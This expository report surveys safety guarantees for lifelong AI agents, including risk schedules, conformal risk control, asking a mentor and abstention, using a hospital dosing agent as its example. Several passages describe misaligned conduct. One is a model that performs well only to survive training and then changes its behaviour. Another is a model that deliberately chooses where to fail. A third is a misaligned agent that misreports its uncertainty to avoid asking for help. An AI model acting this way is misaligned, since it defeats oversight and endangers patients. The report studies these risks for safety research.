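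The product has a drawback for the hospital, because nothing after the first catastrophe affects it. Once an agent has killed one patient, sparing the next does not improve its score. The expected total is a better objective for harm that can happen again.

### A run with no fixed end

If there is no fixed end, the designer has no T to divide the risk by. Let pₜ be the chance of a catastrophe at step t, given none before. The chance of never having one is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. If every pₜ is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the pₜ have a finite sum. Any constant risk above zero therefore makes a catastrophe eventually certain. A risk of 1/(10t) does too, even though it falls to one in ten million by the millionth step, because the risks up to then add up to about 1.4 and the sum grows without limit.

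A schedule that does work is

pₜ = 6d/(π²t²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these risks add up to exactly d. With d = 1%, the agent may take a risk of about one in 165 on its first decision, one in 165 million on its thousandth, and one in 165 trillion on its millionth. The last risk is far too small for test runs to confirm, and more than a million times smaller than the constant risk per decision that gives the same 1% over a million decisions.

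The schedule is so strict later because it allows more than 99.9% of the total risk on the first day. The hospital could instead allow half of d in the first year, a quarter in the second, and so on. At 1,000 decisions a day, the millionth decision falls in the third year, when each decision could carry a risk of about three in a billion. The yearly schedule becomes stricter than the original only after nearly thirty years.

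The total d cannot be zero. In a forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen considers an agent that learns what people value from observation. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a positive probability that they will write that sequence. The agent therefore can't be guaranteed with probability 1 to be safe for its entire life. Cohen thinks it would still be *asymptotically* safe, meaning safe in the long run, because the average rate of flipped bits settles at a level low enough for a competent learner to handle.

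Asymptotic safety alone is a weak guarantee, since an agent that kills its first 1,000 patients and nobody afterwards satisfies it. Cohen asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger. One commenter answered that the argument rules out only certainty, and suggested a "probably approximately correct" bound, under which the agent is close to optimal by a given time with a stated probability. The commenter expected such bounds to hold in simple environments but probably not in general ones. Another pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, whose regret bound relies on an advisor who avoids traps and has some chance of choosing the best action. The commenters are right that many guarantees lie between asymptotic safety and certainty. A guarantee could limit lifetime risk to 1%, or to one in a billion, even though cosmic rays make certainty impossible, and Cohen is willing to accept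 the risk they pose.

### Neyman-Pearson classification

Statisticians already have tools that limit one kind of error separately from the rest. Neyman-Pearson classification does this for yes/no decisions. Call a patient "class 0" if the standard dose would be dangerous and "class 1" if it would be safe. Let R₀ be the share of class 0 patients whom the agent wrongly declares safe, and R₁ the share of class 1 patients whom it wrongly declares at risk. An ordinary classifier minimises the overall error rate,

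P(class 0) × R₀ + P(class 1) × R₁.

If one patient in 1,000 is in danger (class 0), an agent that declares everybody safe has an overall error rate of 0.1% but misses every patient in danger. A Neyman-Pearson classifier instead minimises R₁ subject to R₀ ≤ α.

The obvious way to do this is to adjust the classifier until R₀ is at most α on past data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried it on 1,000 simulated data sets with α = 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true R₀ below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. Their own algorithm works with almost any scoring method:

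1. Set aside a random half of the known class 0 patients. Train the scoring method on the other half and on the class 1 patients, so that a higher score means "more likely safe".
2. Score the n patients set aside, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the smallest rank k for which v(k) ≤ δ, where v(k) is the sum of C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ over j from k to n, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
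4. Declare a new patient safe only if their score is higher than the k-th score on the list.

v(k) is an upper bound on the probability that the true R₀ exceeds α, so the classifier meets its target with probability at least 1 − δ. The strictest available cut-off is the highest score on the list, for which v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ. The method therefore needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) patients in the group set aside, which is 59 when α and δ are both 5%. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives an example where even this can be too many: mesothelioma, a cancer for which the available data contained only 31 cases in all.

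A lifetime guarantee needs far more data. If one patient in 1,000 is in class 0, the agent will encounter about 1,000 of them in a million decisions. To keep the expected number of fatal doses at 0.01, α has to be one in 100,000. Even with δ at 5%, the hospital would have to set aside about 300,000 class 0 patients, 300 times as many as the agent will encounter.

Tong and colleagues also sketch a version for three classes ranked by priority, such as a dangerous cancer, a less dangerous one and a benign tumour. It limits the error on the first class and then the error on the second, so nobody has to weigh the two errors against each other.

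### Conformal risk control

The harm from an order often comes in degrees. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average harm of the next decision. Their method adjusts a setting λ for how cautious the agent is. For the dosing agent, a higher λ could mean that it passes more orders to the pharmacist. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the harm the agent would have done in past case i at setting λ, and let B be the greatest possible harm. The method picks the lowest λ for which

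(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B allows for the next case going as badly as possible. With 999 past cases, B = 1 and α = 1%, the total harm in the past cases may be at most 9. The expected harm in the next case is then at most α. The proof assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, so the next case is no more likely to be bad than any of the others.

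In a test of the method on images of gut polyps, the harm was the share of polyp pixels missed, and the limit was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The guarantee held on average, but many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

The method can also enforce a separate limit for each kind of harm. It works out the λ that each limit requires and uses the most cautious one. But very low limits need very many cases here too. With B = 1, if n + 1 is less than 1/α, no setting passes the test and the method falls back on the most cautious setting available. A limit of one in a hundred million would need about a hundred million past cases with no harm.

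The guarantee also requires that more caution never cause more harm. This condition often fails in medicine. For example, having a pharmacist check an antibiotic order can delay treatment for a patient with sepsis. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected harm can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α is. They address this by counting, at each setting, the worst harm at that setting or any more cautious one, but this is useful only if caution nearly always helps. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the guarantee from stability, a more general property which roughly means that adding one case barely changes the result.

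### What a lifelong agent does to the sampling assumption

Both tools assume that future patients resemble past ones. Tong and colleagues require the patients in each class to be independent draws from one distribution, and name this as a limitation. Conformal risk control needs exchangeable cases. These assumptions fail for a lifelong agent when the hospital opens a ward for premature infants, or whenever the agent's own treatments change which patients return. The agent also keeps learning, so the errors in its old records were made by an earlier version of it.

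Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much the guarantee weakens. The limit rises from α to

α + B × Σᵢ TV(case i, next case),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This sum grows quickly. If each of 999 past cases differs from the next by only 0.001, it comes to 0.999, and the bound then permits almost the greatest possible harm. When the designer knows how much more common each kind of patient has become, giving the past cases suitable weights restores the guarantee. No weights can help with a kind of patient who never appeared before.

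### Why online conformal methods do not suffice

Online conformal methods drop the sampling assumption altogether. The price is that they guarantee only an average over time, because, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains, nobody can then give a useful guarantee for each single prediction. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, describe the standard method. At each step the learner predicts a set of outcomes whose "strangeness" score is at most a threshold qₜ. If the true outcome lies outside the set, eₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The learner then updates the threshold:

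qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α).

A miss raises the threshold and a success lowers it slightly. If scores lie between 0 and B, the number of misses after T steps differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η, whatever the sequence of outcomes. With B = 1, η = 0.1 and α = 0.1%, a million predictions will include between 989 and 1,011 misses.

For safety-critical errors, the lower figure is as worrying as the upper one. After a long run without misses, the learner keeps lowering the threshold until it misses again, even if a miss means that a patient dies of something the agent had ruled out.

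*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) extends the idea from predictions to actions, such as those of a robot moving among pedestrians, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies it to the oversight of AI systems. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) gives the rule as λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η(ε − lₖ), where lₖ is the latest loss, ε is the target, and a higher λ in this version means bolder behaviour. The long-run average loss is at most ε plus a term that shrinks to zero, provided some setting is cautious enough to bring the average down. The rule responds to losses after they occur, so a robot that follows it becomes more careful after it has hit a pedestrian.

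A predictor can also meet a target for average error when its predictions are worthless. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that ignores the data and gives the largest possible set most of the time and the smallest possible set otherwise. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses as a baseline a version that repeats in a fixed cycle. In the hospital, such a predictor could list every outcome for 999 patients and none for the thousandth. It would meet a 0.1% target exactly, but the staff would learn nothing about any patient from it.

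Tightening a limit on the average error rate until it protects everyone can make an agent's predictions uninformative for a very long time. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, requires that the number of misses after t steps never exceed αt, so good performance later cannot make up for an early excess. With α = 10%, the first nine predictions have to list every possible outcome, because even one miss would break the limit. With α = one in a hundred million, the same is true of the first 99,999,999 predictions. At 1,000 predictions a day, the agent could stay within that limit for nearly three centuries without ruling out any outcome.

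The guarantee still requires larger prediction sets when the predictor knows the true distribution perfectly. Liu proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the total extra size over T steps must grow at least like log T if the designer cares only about the total at a known end date. It must grow like the cube root of T if the expected total has to stay low at every date. Gui and colleagues trace a related inefficiency to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor's count of misses varies by about √(α(1 − α)T), or about 32 in a million predictions at α = 0.1%, and holding the count closer to its target than this forces the predictor away from the best sets.

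### Failures that are not random

As the halving algorithm showed, a limit on the number of errors does not limit when they happen. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2016) therefore wants systems that can withstand a small number of errors at the worst possible moments.

He also warns that one mistake counted in a theorem may correspond to many bad decisions, because the learner improves only when someone tells it that it was wrong. If people review a random 1% of decisions, each counted mistake corresponds to about 100 bad decisions on average, so the halving algorithm's ten mistakes would mean about 1,000 bad orders. If the agent stops learning after training, the bound does not apply, and the agent may repeat the same error indefinitely.

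Christiano gives the example of a system that computes whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. It repeatedly splits the range in half, and training checks one randomly chosen branch each time. If the system wrongly believes that 1 is prime, its final answer is wrong, but each check has only a one in 8,000 chance of reaching the error. He concludes that training has to focus on the cases most likely to hold surprises.

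Errors could also be literally adversarial. Christiano describes an admittedly outlandish case in which training selects models for good performance and ends up with one that performs well only to survive. Such a model could behave differently once its survival no longer depends on its performance. He takes comfort that continued training would limit how often this happens, so people could cope with the odd behaviour. Limiting the frequency is less reassuring when the harm is irreparable, since a single well-timed error may be enough to cause it.

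UK AISI raises the same problem about its own research programme, which aims to prove that training makes AI systems honest. Learning theory would usually give such a system a success rate of 1 − ε and treat the failures as random draws from the data. In the worst case, though, an advanced model can choose where to fail. Suppose the dosing agent fails on one decision in 10,000, and failure would be fatal on one decision in 10,000. Over a million decisions, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 if the failures are independent of the danger, but an agent that chooses where to fail can make all 100 failures fatal.

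A reply under the institute's post describes a way to handle this for human error in debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over an answer. The designer assumes that people are wrong on an unknown fraction ε of questions. The protocol checks whether a well-chosen set of such errors could reverse the answer, and reports uncertainty if it could. The designer still has to make an assumption about how often people are wrong, but no longer about which questions they get wrong.

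Another approach is to limit how much damage each failure can do. AISI asks whether designers can restrict what a system is able to do in the remaining ε of cases. It also raises the open question of how to tie an adversary's influence to the severity of failures, and simple cases suggest a possible answer. An intruder who can change a patient's recorded weight by at most 20% can change a dose proportional to weight by at most 20%. An intruder who can rewrite the agent's instructions might cause a hundredfold overdose, unless the pump is built so that it cannot deliver one. Such a pump limits the severity of every failure, including any that the agent causes deliberately.

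## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

An agent can limit the harm from each of its failures by acting alone only in situations similar to ones where its mentor has already shown it what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches its mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls to zero. Kosoy and Cohen had already proved results about agents with mentors, but their methods use Bayesian inference, which is hard to compute in complex environments.

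### The model

At each step t, the agent sees an input xₜ, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. It then either picks an action or queries the mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy πᵐ, which assigns an action to every input. If the agent queries, it learns the mentor's action πᵐ(xₜ) and takes it. As before, the payoff μₜ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on step t, now if the agent takes action y on input x. The agent never observes this payoff.

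For the dosing agent, the n numbers could be measurements from the patient's record, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The mentor is again the senior pharmacist. The agent needs some reason to believe that the pharmacist's answer about one patient applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: for some number L, all inputs x and x′, and every step t,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

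where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The left side compares two ways of treating the same patient x. One uses the dose the pharmacist would choose for x, and the other borrows the dose the pharmacist would choose for x′. If L is 1 and the patients are 0.001 apart, borrowing the dose changes the chance of a catastrophe by at most one in a thousand.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the patient is encoded as numbers. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that records only size, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. Likewise, the encoding has to place two records far apart even if they differ only in a penicillin allergy.

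The agent only needs to measure how far the current input is from certain earlier ones, so it doesn't need to know L or the encoding. But a hospital that wants a figure for its risk does need to know L, because the bounds on risk are proportional to L.

### Why local generalization is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent that makes only a sublinear number of queries has worst-case regret that approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

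The proof constructs a world that is as misleading as local generalization allows:

1. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into f equal bands, more than the agent can query.
2. In each band, toss a coin to decide which of two actions is safe. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the band.
3. Make the other action as dangerous as possible. Its payoff is 1 at the edges of the band and falls with slope L to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle.

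Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one band to the next without breaking the assumption. A query in one band therefore gives no information about any other band.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes a million decisions with 10,000 queries to the mentor. If the inputs are divided into 20,000 bands, the agent can learn the safe action in at most half of them. About 500,000 inputs fall in the remaining bands, and the agent guesses wrong on about 250,000 of these. Each wrong guess has, on average, a one in 80,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so the agent has about a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

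This works only with a suitable number of bands. With a million bands, each wrong guess would do so little harm that even an agent that always guessed wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof uses f = √(gT) bands, where g is the limit on queries and T is the number of decisions, so that f lies between the two.

The construction depends on a mentor whose policy could follow any pattern of coin tosses. No class with a finite VC dimension contains all such patterns, so limiting the mentor's possible policies can rule out the construction.

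### The algorithm

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class Π that the agent knows. An adversary may choose every input if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. If it has only a finite VC dimension, the inputs must be *σ-smooth*. The adversary then chooses a probability distribution instead of an exact input, and no group of inputs can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, patients who would make up 1% of a uniform mix can make up at most 10% of arrivals.

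The class may be infinite, so the designer first replaces it with a *cover*, a finite set in which some policy agrees with the mentor always or nearly always. The designer also chooses a number ε, which controls how cautious the agent is. With two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every policy in the cover the same weight.
2. On each input, query the mentor with probability p = 1/√(εT). After such a query, reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.
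3. If no random query occurs, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights. Its action is the proposal.
4. Among the stored examples, find the nearest one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If it is more than ε^(1/n) away, or there is none, query the mentor and store the answer as a new example.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The first three steps are a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm for online learning. The fourth is the safety check, which ignores examples where the mentor took a different action from the one the agent proposes. If the agent proposes half the standard dose, it needs a similar patient for whom the pharmacist chose half. A nearly identical patient who got the full dose doesn't show that half is safe.

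As a result, the agent never takes an action on its own unless the mentor has taken it in a similar case. It cannot order a hundredfold overdose unless the pharmacist once ordered that dose for a similar patient. When there are more than two actions, the designer runs one copy of the algorithm per action, and each copy predicts whether the mentor would choose that action. The bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

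### Mistakes times cost

The proof limits the number of mistakes and the cost of each mistake separately. A mistake here means that the proposed action differs from the mentor's. Hedge keeps the expected number of mistakes below 2 log N / p², where N is the number of policies in the cover, plus a term for any disagreement between the mentor and the best policy in the cover. The distance check keeps the cost of each mistake below Lε^(1/n), because the agent only borrows actions from inputs within ε^(1/n). Together these give

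regret ≤ (expected number of mistakes) × Lε^(1/n).

Regret is the gap between two products, but the number of mistakes times the loss from each gives an upper bound on a sum. The proof connects the two with an inequality. If all factors lie between 0 and 1, and every factor in one product is at least as large as the matching factor in the other, the gap between the products is at most the sum of the gaps between matching factors.

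For the 1,024 candidate cut-offs on a blood test, the cover can be the class itself. Plaut and colleagues recommend ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). For a million decisions and one measurement, ε is 0.0001, so the agent queries at random on one decision in ten. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 1,386. With L = 1, each mistake adds at most one in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of causing one is at most 14 percentage points higher than the pharmacist's.

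The ordinary regret bound for 1,024 rules allowed about 1,860 more mistakes than the best rule makes, and any of them could be fatal. The new bound allows a similar number of mistakes but limits the danger of each one. The agent doesn't determine which errors are safety-critical. It treats every unfamiliar situation as potentially dangerous, so it also asks about unfamiliar situations where an error would be harmless.

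The agent makes about pT queries at random, or 100,000 in the example. The distance check triggers the rest. In some of these, the agent's proposal was wrong, and there are at most as many of them as there are mistakes. In the others, the proposal was right. Any two of those inputs with the same mentor action must be more than ε^(1/n) apart, because otherwise the earlier one would have made the later one familiar. Only 10,000 such inputs fit between 0 and 1 for each action, so with two actions the agent makes at most about 121,000 queries in total, or 12% of all decisions.

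Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound for the sum of the payoffs. If the payoff is the chance that a decision kills nobody, this also limits how many more fatal decisions the hospital should expect from the agent than from the mentor.

### What happens without a limit on cost

If a single mistake could make catastrophe certain, the agent would have to make no mistakes. Theorem E.3 in the same paper shows that this is impossible in general with a sublinear number of queries, even if the inputs are smooth and the class has finite VC dimension.

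Suppose the pharmacist gives the standard dose to everyone except patients in one narrow range of blood readings, a hundred-thousandth of the scale, and any departure from the pharmacist's choice is fatal. The agent knows all this but not where the range lies. The class of possible policies has a VC dimension of only 2, since no policy can make exceptions for the lowest and highest of three readings but not the middle one. Of a million random patients, about ten fall in the range. With 10,000 queries, the agent can check at most a tenth of the possible locations, so it has about a 90% chance of killing someone.

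Local generalization rules this example out. With L = 1, a range that narrow could add at most one in 200,000 to a patient's risk. The theorem therefore covers only dangers that increase gradually or show up as a large distance in the encoding, not a fatal exception among patients who have similar encodings.

### The bounds at a million decisions

With the recommended ε, the regret bound is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T and the query bound is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) log T. Both bounds contain constants that depend on the class, the smoothness and the spread of the inputs. With all constants set to one, the bounds take the following values after a million decisions.

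| | One measurement (n = 1) | Ten measurements (n = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Regret bound** | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| **Query bound** | 1.4 million | 9.9 million |

Regret cannot exceed 1 and the agent cannot ask more than a million times, so only the 0.14 is informative. The query bound for one measurement is high partly because the final theorem simplifies it. The separate terms in the proof add up to about 123,000 queries, close to the figure for the 1,024 cut-offs. For ten measurements, they still add up to 1.2 million.

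The 0.14 figure depends on a single factor of log T, which the proof supports when the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. For smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension, the proof gives a factor of order (log T)², although the theorem is printed with log T. With the larger factor, the regret bound for one measurement is about 1.3, which is also uninformative.

The bound improves very slowly with longer runs. If its constants are one, guaranteeing regret of at most 1% takes about 13 billion decisions for one measurement, or more than 34,000 years at 1,000 decisions a day. For ten measurements, it takes about 10⁹¹ decisions. An actual agent might do much better than these upper limits, but a hospital could not use them to certify an agent. They are useful because they show that an agent can in principle become both safe and self-sufficient.

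A second algorithm in the paper gives much better figures for a single measurement. It applies when the mentor's policy divides the scale into at most K ranges and uses one action in each, so a cut-off has K = 2. The algorithm divides the scale into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer for later patients in the same interval. After a set number of patients have fallen in an interval, the algorithm splits it in half. It keeps the earlier answer for the half containing the patient it asked about, and asks again only in the other half.

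Only the interval that contains the cut-off can produce mistakes. Each split halves the loss from any further mistake, so the total loss stays small even if an adversary keeps sending patients close to the cut-off. If g is the number of intervals per unit of the scale, regret is at most 2LKT/g², and the number of queries is at most g × (spread of the inputs + 4). With a million decisions, L = 1 and g = 20,000, regret is at most 1%, and the agent asks at most 100,000 times.

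This works even if the cut-off can be any real number, which gives the class an infinite Littlestone dimension. An adversary can still force repeated mistakes, as in ordinary online learning, but here they become almost harmless. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for every class with finite VC dimension when an adversary chooses the inputs.

### Doing the job as well as avoiding catastrophe

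An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still be of little use. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues add rewards and let each action affect the probabilities of the next state. The mentor and the agent start from the same state and proceed separately for T steps. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, so an agent that enters Hell when its mentor would have gone to Heaven has regret T − 1.

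Local generalization now applies to the next state. If the agent borrows the mentor's action from a state at distance r, the probability of any set of next states changes by at most Lr. The proof then has three stages, which the authors call reductions because each turns one problem into another:

1. **From complete feedback to occasional queries.** Take any online learner that does well when it sees every correct answer. Let it see the answers on only k randomly chosen decisions, on average. If its regret is at most R(k) over k decisions with complete feedback, its regret over T decisions is now at most (T/k) × R(k).
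2. **From occasional queries to avoiding catastrophe.** Follow this learner in familiar states, and ask the mentor whenever the nearest relevant example is more than ε away. The added risk is then at most Lε times the bound on mistakes.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** Keep the algorithm unchanged. Its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) times the bound on added risk.

The first two stages let the designer replace Hedge with a better learner. With 1,024 cut-offs, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes if it sees every answer. If it sees a random tenth of the answers, the limit rises to 100. With L = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the added risk is at most 1%, compared with 14% for Hedge with about the same number of queries.

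The third stage is surprising because avoiding catastrophe in one environment does not normally guarantee high reward there. The stage works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so they cannot influence its actions. The bound on added risk therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and the proof can choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving to particular states.

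The proof then divides the lost reward into the part lost because the agent acts worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches, and the part lost because it reaches worse states. With suitable payoffs, the bound on added risk also limits how much more likely the mentor is than the agent to be in any given set of states. The difference in states therefore reduces the reward by at most that bound on each step, or T times the bound over the whole run.

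The resulting theorem gives regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) log T, and the number of queries grows with the same power of T. Both are sublinear, so the average loss per step and the rate of asking go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee that allows an unlimited number of states and requires neither resets nor the assumption that every error is recoverable. Earlier regret guarantees with a mentor, including Kosoy's, assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

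The exponent is 3/4 for one measurement and 21/22 for ten. With constants of one and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bound over a million steps is about 437,000 for one measurement and more than seven million for ten. The bound for ten is uninformative because the agent can lose at most a million. An earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for environments where every error is recoverable, has the same exponent. So when the agent has a mentor, the possibility of irreparable errors need not increase the exponent.

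### Running without a known end

All these algorithms need to know T in advance, because it determines how often the agent asks and which inputs count as familiar. A lifelong agent has no fixed end, but Plaut and colleagues write that standard "doubling" methods remove the need to know T. The agent runs for T₀ decisions, restarts with settings for 2T₀, then for 4T₀, and so on. The question is whether the total added risk stays finite over an endless life. The derivation that follows is this report's own.

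Call the first run stage 0, so that stage i lasts 2ⁱT₀ decisions. For the original algorithm, the added risk in stage i is at most

C(2ⁱT₀)^(−a) log(2ⁱT₀), with a = 1/(2n + 1),

where C is a constant. This bound holds in every stage regardless of what happened earlier, because the theorem lets the adversary respond to the agent's past behaviour. The inequality that links products and sums also applies across stages, so the total added risk is at most the sum of the separate bounds. With q = 2^(−a), the sum is

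C T₀^(−a) × [log T₀/(1 − q) + q log 2/(1 − q)²].

The total is finite because q is less than 1, and it stays finite with the extra logarithm for smooth inputs. The rate of asking still falls to zero as long as the spread of the inputs stays bounded.

However, the total is now a constant that depends on the length of the first stage, so it no longer goes to zero as the run gets longer. With one measurement, C = 1 and a first stage of a million decisions, the bound is 0.80, compared with 0.14 for the first stage alone. Reducing the bound to 1% requires settings for a first stage of about 3.6 trillion decisions. With random patients, an agent with those settings would still be asking the mentor about nearly every patient after its first million decisions.

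The interval method does much better. Let g = T^(3/4), L = 1 and K = 2, with readings between 0 and 1. The added risk in a stage of length T is then at most 4/√T, and the total over all stages is at most about 3.4 times the first stage's bound. If the first stage lasts two million decisions, the total added risk stays below 1% however long the agent runs. The agent asks on at most about 13% of decisions in the first stage, and this limit falls by about a sixth with each new stage. So the method can give a useful guarantee for an endless run when there is one measurement and one cut-off.

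The no-regret theorem does not hold with the restarts. Its proof multiplies the added risk by T, which gives sublinear regret only if the risk shrinks as T grows. If the risk is a constant 1%, the bound on lost reward is about 1% of T.

A better proof could not solve this problem. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of entering Hell in its first stage, when the mentor would have gone to Heaven. In expectation, it then loses about 1% of the available reward on every later step. The same is true of any agent that does not know T and has a fixed chance of making such an error. So although doubling can keep the lifetime risk below a stated bound, it cannot make the average loss of reward go to zero.

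### Objections to relying on a mentor

An obvious objection is that the guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, and mentors make mistakes. Plaut and colleagues reply that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. They add that even if the mentor's policy will eventually cause a catastrophe, the bound still limits how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

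This reply covers a mentor whose policy is consistently a little unsafe, but not one who makes occasional mistakes. In the model, the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input and follows a policy from a known class. A tired pharmacist who misreads a record violates both assumptions. The agent then stores the wrong dose as an example, which can make that dose look familiar for every similar patient. A hospital would have to check the stored answers, especially those that many later decisions rely on.

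Mentors can also be slow. In the model, the mentor answers before the agent has to act, but a pharmacist may take an hour. Plaut suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. This is reasonable only if waiting is safe, and it isn't for a patient with sepsis.

The number of questions is a related problem. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and asks for help with 12% of them sends the pharmacist 120 questions. It also asks more often early on, when it has few examples. Plaut accepts that asking becomes unworkable if there are too many agents for each supervisor. He argues that nobody should deploy high-stakes agents that people cannot at least partly supervise, but thinks commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. For this reason he also studies agents that act cautiously without help.

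The requirement for exact distances is harder to satisfy. Plaut and colleagues compare it to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which they call a major open problem. They argue that recognising an unfamiliar state is still easier than constructing a full encoding in which local generalization holds. The proof would still work with moderate errors in the detector. If true distances were at most twice the measured ones, the bound on the harm from each mistake would only double. But if the detector classed an entirely new kind of patient as familiar, the proof would give no useful limit on the harm.

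Every part of the method works less well in high dimensions, and real patient records contain far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when the dimension n is large, because the agent needs many queries to cover the space. They suggest that collecting a set of examples before deployment could greatly reduce the number of queries. A hospital has such examples in its old prescriptions, but these cannot cover drugs or patients that are new to it.

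The computation can be impractical too. For smooth inputs, the original algorithm uses a cover of up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension. With ε = 0.0001, that limit is 410,000 policies when d is 1 and about 10⁵⁶ when d is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and point to methods that avoid building such covers explicitly.

Finally, Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its designer's, would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. But he intends the method to be part of training, which may continue during deployment, rather than a way to catch such agents after deployment. The designer would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that asking for help gives it useful information.

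The reply explains why a well-designed agent would ask, but not how to confirm that training has produced such an agent. This problem does not arise in the theorems, because the rule for asking is a fixed part of the algorithm. A hospital could keep some of that protection by running the distance check in separate software that the agent cannot change. The software would block any order without a nearby precedent. The agent might still describe patients misleadingly, so the software would need to read their records directly.

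## Abstaining when nobody can be asked

An agent with a mentor can refer the cases it does not understand to that mentor. At three in the morning, or when one pharmacist supervises a thousand agents, nobody may be available to handle them. The agent can then abstain, which means giving no answer or falling back on a policy already known to be safe.

Prediction is the simplest setting for studying this. Suppose the dosing agent only has to say whether the standard dose is safe for a patient. A wrong answer is then the serious error and saying "I don't know" is the tolerable one, so a guarantee can limit each separately.

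### Answering only when all hypotheses agree

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner *reliable* if the program it produces outputs "yes" only when the right answer is yes, "no" only when it is no, and "I don't know" otherwise. A program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable but useless, so they also require that, with high probability, the program outputs "I don't know" on only a small fraction of inputs from the source that supplied its training examples.

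Like the halving algorithm, their method keeps a list of the hypotheses consistent with the examples seen so far, called the *version space*. But it answers only if all of them agree. The true hypothesis is always among them, so a unanimous answer is always right.

Suppose the standard dose is dangerous above some cut-off on a blood test, and the candidate cut-offs are 10, 20, 30 and 40. A reading of 5 is safe under all four, and a reading of 45 is dangerous under all four. A reading of 25 is dangerous if the cut-off is 10 or 20 but safe if it is 30 or 40, so the learner abstains. If the dose later proves safe at 25, the learner rules out 10 and 20. After that, it is unsure only about readings between 30 and 40.

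Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, use the same rule when an adversary picks the inputs. In their KWIK framework, a single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the learner must keep the probability of failure below a stated level. It may abstain only a limited number of times. After each abstention the learner sees the right answer, which for the dosing agent might come from a blood test the next day. The inputs may follow any pattern, so they may depend on the learner's earlier answers, as they do when an agent's decisions affect which patients return.

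Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so a class of |H| hypotheses allows at most |H| − 1 abstentions. With 1,024 cut-offs, an adversary can force all 1,023. If the highest cut-off is the true one, the adversary sends a patient just above the lowest candidate, then a patient just above the next lowest, and continues up the list. The halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes on the same class, so avoiding those ten mistakes can require 1,023 abstentions.

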